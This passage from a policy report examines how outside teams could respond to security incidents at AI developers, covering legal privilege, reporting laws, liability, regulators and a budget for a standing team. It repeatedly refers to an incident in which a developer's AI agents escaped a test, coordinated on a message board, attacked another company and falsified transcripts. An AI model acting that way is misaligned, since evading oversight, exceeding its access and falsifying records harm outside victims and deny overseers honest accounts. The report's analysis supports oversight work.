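In January 2021 the law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute with a former client, a Chinese exile whose confidential information hackers had stolen. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, one by its usual security vendor to restore the business and another through outside lawyers to prepare for litigation. The court found little evidence that the first had produced any findings. Alston & Bird (2021) explain that Clark Hill's understanding of the breach seemed to come entirely from the second investigation, and that Clark Hill had wanted security expertise rather than legal advice. The court therefore rejected both kinds of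 privilege.

In July 2021, the convenience store chain Rutter's lost its attempt to keep an investigation report privileged. Its lawyers had hired the investigation company Kroll to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. The judge reasoned that Rutter's could hardly have commissioned the report because of a lawsuit when it did not yet know whether there had been a breach, and a company witness accepted that Kroll would have done the work anyway. Attorney-client privilege also failed because the report contained facts, not legal advice.

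The Rutter's ruling is the most awkward of the three for an AI developer, because the developer's first question after an alarm will often be whether anyone copied the weights, and an honest contract with the responders would include that question.

These trial court decisions do not bind other judges, and some companies have won. National Law Review's *Capital One Required to Produce Forensic Report in Class Action* notes that a court protected a report on a breach at the credit bureau Experian. In 2015 the retailer Target kept most of its disputed documents secret after running two separate investigations, one for the payment card companies and one to help its lawyers.

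An AI developer could divide the work in the same way. The on-site team would contain the breach, establish what happened and write a report on the assumption that plaintiffs will read it. A smaller team, working for outside lawyers under a separate contract, would assess legal questions. In the invented case, the on-site team would record that an engineer restarted a container, and the lawyers' team would consider whether the restart broke a promise to a customer.

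Running separate investigations costs more, and employees may have to answer the same questions twice. The approach also fails if only the lawyers' team finds out how the intruder got in, as it did for Clark Hill. OpenAI made similar arrangements after the Hugging Face attack, with CrowdStrike assisting its lawyers while METR and Redwood wrote for publication. But OpenAI also told the public that CrowdStrike had validated key findings. If OpenAI relied on that endorsement in court, plaintiffs could argue they were entitled to see the work behind it.

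Signing a contract before a breach gets responders to the site sooner, but Capital One's existing contract made Mandiant's report look like an ordinary business document. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure ordered of data breach incident response report prepared for outside counsel* argues that the order to disclose the report discourages companies from working with forensic firms on prevention. JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged* suggests having a law firm keep the investigators on retainer. That may help, but lawyers also hired the investigators for Clark Hill and Rutter's, and courts still ordered those reports disclosed. An AI developer would do better to accept that the main report may be disclosed and have the team leave opinions about blame out of it.

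### What the government can do with the information

Companies also worry that an agency will release what they tell it or use the information to punish them. Three federal schemes reduce this risk:

| Scheme | What it protects | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical signs of an attack, and defences against it | Due to expire on 11 December | Yes, like other private companies |
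| Protected critical infrastructure information programme | Voluntary submissions about the security of critical infrastructure | No expiry date | Unclear |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) | Incident reports to CISA | Reporting duties await a final rule | Probably, if the final rule is as broad as the proposal |

The 2015 act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing indicators if they follow its rules, such as removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Agencies cannot release the indicators under freedom of information law or use them to regulate a company's lawful activities. Sharing them does not waive privilege. But the act does not cover most of what a full investigation produces, such as an account of why staff ignored a warning. A regulator can also demand the same records directly from the company.

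The act has lapsed twice since September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

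On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a spending bill that might also carry the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the text was still under negotiation. If the act lapses again, information that companies have already shared will stay protected, but sharing anything new would be riskier, which could matter a great deal to a developer in the middle of a breach.

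The protected critical infrastructure information programme covers more than indicators, so a company could also submit a description of its security weaknesses. If the company requests protection in writing, agencies and private plaintiffs generally cannot use the submission in a civil case without its consent. Prosecutors can still use it in a criminal investigation, and any of these parties can obtain the same facts elsewhere. The programme covers systems whose loss would seriously harm the country's security, economy or public health. A developer could argue that this includes a model that hospitals or power companies rely on, but the argument would be harder to make for an unreleased model.

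CIRCIA will require covered companies to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. In return, plaintiffs cannot obtain the reports through discovery, and regulators cannot punish a company using information they learned only from its report. If a company does not report, CISA can subpoena it and pass the information it obtains through the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators.

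CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule on cyber incident reporting to the White House for review on 1 October (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). It was still under review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027 and cover most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology. That would include the large AI developers. CISA may still narrow the definition of covered companies after complaints that it was too broad, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

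### Permission to watch the network

Responders often need to read network traffic as it passes. The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept electronic communications unless an exception applies, and lets the people affected sue. One party's consent is usually enough under the Act, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent, and allows claims of $5,000 per violation.

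A company can also consent to less than its contractor assumes. Several drug companies hired Pharmatrak to compare traffic on their websites, on the understanding that it would not collect personal information, but it collected some anyway. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the drug companies had not consented to this collection by agreeing to the service. Pharmatrak eventually won because it had not intended to intercept the information, but responders who deliberately record traffic could not use that defence. Similarly, a developer that invites a team to look for an intruder has not necessarily agreed to let the team read its customers' prompts.

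While it is in force, the 2015 act lets a company authorise outsiders in writing to monitor its systems for a cybersecurity purpose, despite any other law, and bars lawsuits over monitoring that follows the act's rules. The act should cover a search for stolen passwords in network traffic, but it might not cover a behaviour specialist who reads customers' conversations to find out why a model acts strangely.

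A developer should therefore also get consent through login screens, employment contracts and customer terms, which can state that outside responders, including government staff, may monitor the systems during a breach. Customers in the European Union have further rights, and the developer would normally need a written contract limiting what responders may do with those customers' personal data.

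With the owner's permission, investigators working for the federal government can also intercept an intruder's communications without the intruder's consent, as long as they do not capture anyone else's. Separating the intruder's communications from everyone else's could be difficult on a busy cluster that serves thousands of customers.

### Who pays for damage

Responders can disconnect the wrong machine, corrupt a saved model or miss an intruder. Who pays for the resulting damage depends largely on whether the responders are federal staff, contractors or volunteers.

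Federal employees are generally not personally liable for negligence at work. An injured company can instead claim against the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the Act makes an exception for decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), federal regulators had helped to manage a failing savings bank, and its former chairman sued the government for $100 million. The Supreme Court ruled that the exception could cover even day-to-day management decisions.

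A developer would therefore probably bear its own losses if a federal team weighed the risks and recommended a shutdown that turned out to be unnecessary. It would have a better claim if a responder had ignored a step that the agency's rules required.

The Federal Tort Claims Act does not make the government liable for the negligence of independent contractors, so the developer would have to claim against the firm. Incident response contracts commonly limit the firm's liability, sometimes to its fee. If a developer rents 50,000 AI chips at $2 an hour each, an idle cluster costs $100,000 an hour, and a limit of $500,000 would cover only five hours of downtime.

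A contractor may err by doing too little. The casino company Affinity Gaming sued the security firm Trustwave in 2015, alleging that Trustwave had wrongly told it a breach was contained. According to the complaint, Mandiant later found that the intruder still had access. A similar mistake at an AI developer could let a thief finish copying the model weights, and the responder's insurance would probably not cover the loss.

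The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects unpaid volunteers for non-profits and government bodies from personal liability for ordinary negligence. It does not protect the organisation that sent them. A specialist borrowed from another AI developer would still draw a salary, so the act might not apply. METR's staff are employees of a non-profit, so they would not count as volunteers.

The simplest solution is for the developer to agree in advance to cover losses from ordinary mistakes by the responders, including claims its customers bring against them. The responders would remain liable for recklessness and for leaking secrets. A small non-profit could not accept the job on any other terms, because one lawsuit over an idle cluster could bankrupt it. Where possible, the developer's own staff should also order and carry out each shutdown, so that nobody later disputes who made the decision.

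### Findings that start a deadline

Some notification duties begin when a company reaches a particular conclusion. A company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Under European Union law, a company must normally notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. Every American state also requires companies by law to tell residents when certain personal information is stolen.

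The theft of weights alone would probably not trigger most of the privacy duties, but it could easily be material to investors. Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, so it may soon have to judge whether such a theft is material. If a response team tells the company that theft is "highly likely", its lawyers may press for "possible" instead, because the stronger wording makes it harder to argue that the company did not yet know enough to judge materiality.

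Concealing a breach can have much worse consequences than reporting it. In 2016 hackers copied the data of 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony.

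A response team can avoid much of this conflict by recording when it learned each fact and leaving the legal decision to someone else. Early notices can be short. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) proposes that where fast reporting would interfere with repair work, AI laws should require only a simple notice at first and a full report later. American securities rules let the attorney general delay a public disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A developer might need this delay if the thief did not yet know that the theft had been discovered.

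### The FTC inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covers METR.

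On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards. The demands also covered marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An internal account of a breach could therefore become evidence that the company had misled customers about its security.

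Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The demand became public the day the company filed to list its shares, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

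The companies' openness may not be the only reason for the inquiry. Infobae traces it to incidents reported since July, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI publicly disclosed its own part in it. A company that had kept quiet might still have received the same demands, and would also have had to explain its silence.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters that reviews of incident logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own, Infobae reports. If he is right, a company cannot easily blame a rogue model. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI included questions about the agents' instructions and reasoning, so the two groups' answers could support or undermine his claim.

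METR's inclusion could discourage other outside investigators. According to Curi's source, the FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse anyone from complying with a government demand, and researchers who are not working for lawyers have little claim to privilege. Even if METR did nothing wrong, answering 50 pages of questions would take up a small organisation's time.

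An on-site team can reduce its exposure by leaving the evidence with the developer, so that regulators have less reason to ask the team for it. The team's contract should require it to tell the developer about any demand for evidence, where the law permits, so that the developer can object. The contract should not require the team to resist demands on the developer's behalf, because that would make an independent investigator look like part of the defence.

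### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal promise that those who act or report in good faith will not be penalised for it. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that provide information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of information and incident reports as the second most important way to improve AI security. A company is unlikely to share such information if its lawyers expect every report to become evidence against it.

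The main objection to a safe harbour is that it may protect negligence. If calling an outside team had given OpenAI immunity for letting its test continue in June, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own costs. Developers would also have less reason to spend money on preventing breaches.

Lawmakers have tried narrower versions. The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of each, because it had an outside victim:

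| Version | Existing example | Could Hugging Face still seek compensation? | Would it encourage a developer to call for help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence for companies that followed a recognised security standard | Ohio's 2018 data protection law | Not if a similar defence applied and OpenAI had met the standard | Very little, because it rewards earlier precautions |
| Limits on how the government may use voluntary reports | Australia's 2024 cyber laws | Yes | Somewhat, though regulators can demand the same records separately |
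| No fine for reporting an unintentional mistake promptly | The reporting system for American pilots | Yes | Yes, for minor incidents |
| Privilege for the investigators' analysis, but not the original records | The 2005 American law on patient safety | Yes, using the logs and testimony | Yes, because candid criticism is harder to use in court |

A legal defence based on meeting security standards would suit frontier developers poorly. Ohio's law accepts several established standards for ordinary companies, but a company can meet one of them and still be unable to protect model weights from a foreign government. Florida's governor vetoed a broad version of this defence in 2024, partly because he thought it would leave consumers with too little recourse.

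Privilege for the analysis is the most promising option, but it has a serious weakness because OpenAI's transcripts and custom logs are hard to interpret without the company's help, whereas any doctor the plaintiff hires can understand hospital records. Hugging Face might receive a million messages and still be unable to prove what had happened. Any such law should therefore let courts use the team's factual findings and exclude only its opinions about causes and blame, much as the NTSB's rules do.

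A developer should lose the protection if it destroys logs, lies to the response team or waits weeks to call for help. The protection also should not cover a company that knowingly left a dangerous flaw open, because the fear of being sued encourages companies to fix such flaws. Under these conditions, OpenAI could have asked for help on 27 June, when its staff first found the agents' message board, without giving future plaintiffs the team's opinion of its mistakes. Hugging Face could still have used the facts to seek compensation.

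## Who could send a team, and on what authority

No American law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone when its staff found the agents' message board on 27 June. An outside team can set off only after someone calls it, so the timing of the call affects how much evidence is left when the team arrives. Several governments now have reporting rules for AI developers, but these mainly keep officials informed and do not provide for sending help.

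### Which breaches a developer has to report

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term that all three laws define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The laws define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model does something such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
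- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a spy copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would therefore have nothing to report under that heading. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, confirms that weight theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

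The catastrophic-risk heading would not normally cover a theft either, because the model itself has to do something harmful. A theft by the developer's own agents might qualify if the loss exceeded $1 billion, since the law counts losses of intangible property. But lawyers could argue that a developer that still has a copy of its weights has not lost them.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack on Hugging Face may also fall outside the definition. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the part on deception could apply. They think one could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, and that OpenAI's test was not designed to provoke this deception. The hardest condition to meet is increased catastrophic risk, because the attack was so far from causing mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

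They wrote in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide their activity. METR and Redwood later found that agents had falsified some transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. A developer may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that governments cannot get this information without the report.

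The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of weights by an outsider or by the model itself, even if no one is hurt. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and Meta has refused.

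| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Voluntary, from August 2025 |
| **Does weight theft count without injury?** | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, as a serious security breach |
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious security breach, and 2 to 15 days for other incidents |
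| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Right of entry under the reporting rules** | None | None | None | None |

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois uses the same test, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

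A developer's report to the state gives only the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Officials in California and Illinois can pass the report to the federal government, but neither state's law provides for sending investigators. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report in California.

New York could require more from developers without passing another law. Its new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster notes that these can include new reporting requirements. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to go further by covering model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and by giving authorities power to investigate.

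From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety policies. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on site. An auditor could learn a lot about a developer's systems but would have no duty to return during a breach.

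Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine developers that refuse. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. These powers could help establish why an agent misbehaved, but they do not allow the Commission to enter a data centre and copy the memory of a compromised machine.

### A trigger that does not wait for harm

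Even the 72-hour deadlines are too long for collecting evidence, because some of it can disappear within an hour. A developer and a response team would therefore need a contract with earlier triggers, such as an unexplained read of the weight files or an agent gaining administrator control of a system outside its test. The second trigger would have brought a team to OpenAI on 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

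State law could help enforce such a promise. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they respond to critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. If a developer's framework said it would call an outside team after certain events, the state could fine it for failing to do so. The fine is capped at $1 million per violation, which would not worry a large developer much, but the broken promise would also be public evidence against it.

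The developer could later remove the promise from its framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This arrangement would not require a new law, although the team would still enter by invitation.

### What governments and researchers have proposed

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that NIST work with AI and cybersecurity companies to make sure that incident response teams' standards, procedures and equipment, such as fly-away kits, take account of AI. It also recommends revising CISA's response playbooks and creating a centre where companies and government can share information about threats to AI.

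The passage is about preparing existing teams for AI system failures, especially failures that could disrupt essential services. It does not propose a special team for AI developers. A kit that helps responders deal with a faulty AI system at a hospital may be of little use on a cluster with thousands of AI chips.

Progress on the plan appears limited. *AI Security Priorities*, published the year after the plan, still treated an information-sharing centre for AI as something to create. It described current response practices as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It also found gaps in the membership and security information sharing of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates some of the leading developers.

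An earlier framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, left the response to developers (Tech Policy Press, 2024). The developer would prepare for incidents, watch for them, respond and recover, coordinating with CISA in severe cases. The framework covers models already in public use, and nobody from outside would check the developer's account of an incident.

Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's outside assessors, has proposed giving the government much more power. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident.

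Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws. If a user without that expertise did so with the model's help, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the user did no damage. The developer could also have to report a theft of the weights if its case for that claim relied on safeguards that the thief could remove.

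The agency could then coordinate containment across government. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) gives the example of someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, in which case the agency might bring together experts in AI, weapons and pandemics. The agency could also investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to fix similar weaknesses. Investigators could question the model extensively and would have some access to its internal workings.

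The proposal covers only publicly released models, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased one. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. Because developers write their own cases, they could make fewer or vaguer claims and so have less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn about a similar incentive in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them.

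The experts behind *AI Security Priorities* scored several related projects. Fourteen people took part in the workshop that rated importance, and seven others estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness as:

**average importance / (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))**

| Project | Importance, from −10 to 100 | Cost-effectiveness |
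|---|---:|---:|
| Share government intelligence on threats with AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Build an organisation for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Write recommendations for sharing incident reports | 32.50 | 0.59 |
| Write AI-specific incident response recommendations | 11.50 | 1.00 |

The agenda combines the first three projects into one priority, which ranks second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It ranks sixth because of the recommendations for sharing reports, which take little effort to write. Building an organisation to handle the reports scored much lower. The response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness because they also take little effort, though the experts thought them much less important than sharing information.

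The scores are rough. The researchers converted a rating of 4 out of 5 to 10 points and a rating of 5 to 100. If all 14 experts rated a project, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would raise its average by more than 6 points, over half the playbooks' score. Some of the lead researchers also work for the testing company Irregular, which disclosed that it could benefit from several of the recommendations.

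None of the agenda's 18 priorities is a standing response team, so the rankings are not evidence that experts want one. The rankings do support some of what a team would need, since the agenda recommends practising for model theft and deciding beforehand who can isolate a system or stop a training job.

### Who could host the team

No existing organisation has the authority, skills and independence to do the whole job:

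| Host | Authority | Speed | Most relevant skills | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Helps when a company asks | Depends on available staff | Forensics and threat intelligence | No commercial tie, but subject to political direction |
| US and UK AI institutes | Voluntary agreements with developers | Not organised for emergencies | Testing models and studying agents | Public bodies that depend on developers' cooperation |
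| FBI | Can obtain warrants and seize evidence | Can send specialists within hours | Criminal investigation | Strong, though the developer may be a suspect |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | Formal requests take time | Evaluating models | Strong, but it also enforces the law |
| Industry mutual-aid body | Contract between members | Hours, if members release staff | Clusters, training and model behaviour | Weak, because members investigate each other |
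| Retained private firm | Contract | Hours to two days | Forensics and recovery | The client pays |
| Embedded evaluators | Contract | Already inside | Model behaviour and the developer's systems | Depend on the developer for access |

CISA is the natural successor to the teams that visited power plants and water utilities. Federal law lets it help private companies respond to incidents when they ask. But its staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, and it also has to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. A developer could not count on CISA to have several people available who understood AI clusters.

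The American and British AI institutes are better at studying models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements. Their staff could help a forensic team read transcripts and design experiments. Neither institute has a public role in repairing hacked networks, and a British team would have to fly a long way to reach most frontier developers.

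The FBI can send its Cyber Action Team across the country within hours. It is the right organisation to pursue someone who has stolen model weights, but it would be an awkward first choice after an escape by a developer's own AI agents, because employees might worry that the agents' intrusion was a crime and that investigators could blame them or their employer for it.

An industry body could borrow staff from AI developers, who know the most about frontier models. American power companies already have a programme for lending each other cybersecurity specialists. But utilities in different states rarely compete for customers, so they have less to fear from each other than AI developers do. Developers would have to agree on who could see what information, and avoid breaking competition law by sharing commercial plans.

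Retained firms can start soonest, and using them requires no new institution. A firm could hire specialists in agent behaviour or work with a non-profit such as METR. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the client controls the scope and can choose a different firm next time.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could be the first outsiders to notice that a breach was more serious than staff believed. They could also ask the company to preserve records before another team arrived, but they are generally not trained to contain an intruder.

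A workable arrangement would have a private or non-profit team enter under a contract with the developer, while the FBI pursued any outside attacker and CISA supplied intelligence. The AI institutes could lend specialists. To make the team less dependent on one client, several developers could pay into a common fund run by a board they did not control. The contract would set the same triggers and scope for every developer, so none could narrow them after a breach.

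The EU already pays for responders in a somewhat similar way. Its Cybersecurity Reserve signs up private firms in advance to help with major cyberattacks, mainly on governments and essential services. If nobody needs the reserved time, the firms can use it for preparation.

### What a small standing team would need

A team that investigates both intruders and agents needs at least six roles on each shift: a leader, a disk and memory specialist, a network and cloud specialist, an AI cluster specialist, an agent behaviour specialist, and someone to keep the custody record and run the AI analysts. Two 12-hour shifts would need 12 people.

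Keeping all 12 ready to leave at any moment would be expensive. Instead, six could be on call and the second shift could follow within a day. If each person is on call one week in four, the team needs 24 responders, four for each role. That would leave three others in each role who could fill the second shift.

Some of those 18 will be ill, on holiday or busy. If each has a 75 per cent chance of being available, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one person for every role is about 91 per cent. Training people to cover a second role would raise that chance, but it would fall around public holidays, when attackers know that many staff are away.

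The following budget assumes six visits a year, one exercise a year at each of six developers, and no payment from the developer for computing:

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Responders | 24 people at $400,000 each, including benefits and on-call pay | $9.6 million |
| Support staff | 4 people at $250,000 each | $1.0 million |
| Offices, equipment and security | Fixed allowance | $1.5 million |
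| Exercises | 6 at $100,000 each | $0.6 million |
| Travel | 6 visits at $100,000 each | $0.6 million |
| Computing for AI analysts | 6 investigations at $400,000 each | $2.4 million |
| **Total** | | **$15.7 million** |

The computing figure comes from METR and Redwood's estimate for their work at OpenAI. The other amounts are assumptions, and pay is the most uncertain. If the eight AI specialists cost $1 million each, the total would rise to $20.5 million. The budget assumes developers pay for any damage the team causes by mistake, so it includes no large insurance bill.

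Split among six developers, $15.7 million is about $2.6 million each. The full amount is about what it would cost to leave 50,000 AI chips, rented at $2 an hour each, idle for six and a half days. A frontier developer can easily afford this, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Part-time responders would make the team cheaper. If 16 of the 24 were reservists paid for a fifth of their time, the total cost would fall to about $10.6 million. Most reservists would have other employers, though, which might be AI developers or security firms with an interest in the investigation. The team would need enough reservists that it could exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.

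Six visits a year is a guess, but it is close to ICS-CERT's average of about five. ICS-CERT visited in slightly under 3 per cent of reported cases. At that rate, 200 reports a year from AI developers would lead to about six visits.

The number of reports could be far higher. Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that tens of thousands of AI incidents were under review. Visiting 3 per cent of 20,000 incidents would mean 600 visits, too many for a small team. Most incidents in such a large count are probably minor, so the team would need strict criteria for making a visit and a way to handle the rest remotely.

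Serious cases could also overlap. If six two-week investigations started at random times during the year, about one in five would begin while another was under way. The real figure could be higher, because one flaw in widely used software could affect several developers at once. With 24 people, the team could fully staff one case but send only a small group to the second.

### Objections to a standing team

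A developer's own staff will nearly always act first, while a visiting team has to travel and ask basic questions, which take up engineers' time when the company can least spare it. If speed were the only aim, the money for a visiting team would be better spent on more in-house staff and better monitoring.

But besides the problem of speed, OpenAI's responders did not see why the message board mattered, even though they found it early. An outside team could give a second opinion by phone within minutes and send people only if the case was serious. Yearly exercises would reduce the number of basic questions.

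Serious cases may also be too rare to justify a full-time team. If each of the six visits occupied 12 people for two weeks, including time to write the report, the visits would use about 13 per cent of the working time of 24 responders. Highly paid specialists might leave if they spent the rest of the year waiting.

Staff could also run exercises, test whether developers' logs would support an investigation, and give remote advice on smaller incidents. But if there were only one or two serious cases a year, a small permanent core with reservists would make more sense than 24 full-time staff.

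A team with access to every major developer would be an attractive target for spies, as METR has already been for hackers. *AI Security Priorities* similarly warns that a breach of any system for sharing incident reports could increase the risks the system was meant to reduce. Strict rules for visitors would reduce the risk from a visiting team but not remove it, so a developer with excellent security and an honest internal investigation might be slightly safer without visitors. However, outsiders cannot tell in advance which developers these are, and the visit is partly a way to find out. The risk is easier to justify after a suspected theft of model weights than after a break-in to a payroll system.

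Government involvement may make employees less candid and developers slower to call for help, even if the official on the team only wants to help with repairs. A private team would avoid some of this but would not receive government intelligence unless officials had another way to pass it on. The official could instead work from outside the company, sending warnings to the team and receiving only the technical details needed to identify the attacker. A regulator could still demand the team's report later, so legal protection for the team's opinions would still matter.

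Apollo's proposal would make the problem worse by letting one agency investigate an incident and then order developers to change their procedures. An engineer who admitted a mistake would be speaking to the people who could impose new rules because of it. Ortega uses aviation as one of his models, but in aviation the NTSB investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. A government that adopted his proposal could separate the two jobs in the same way.
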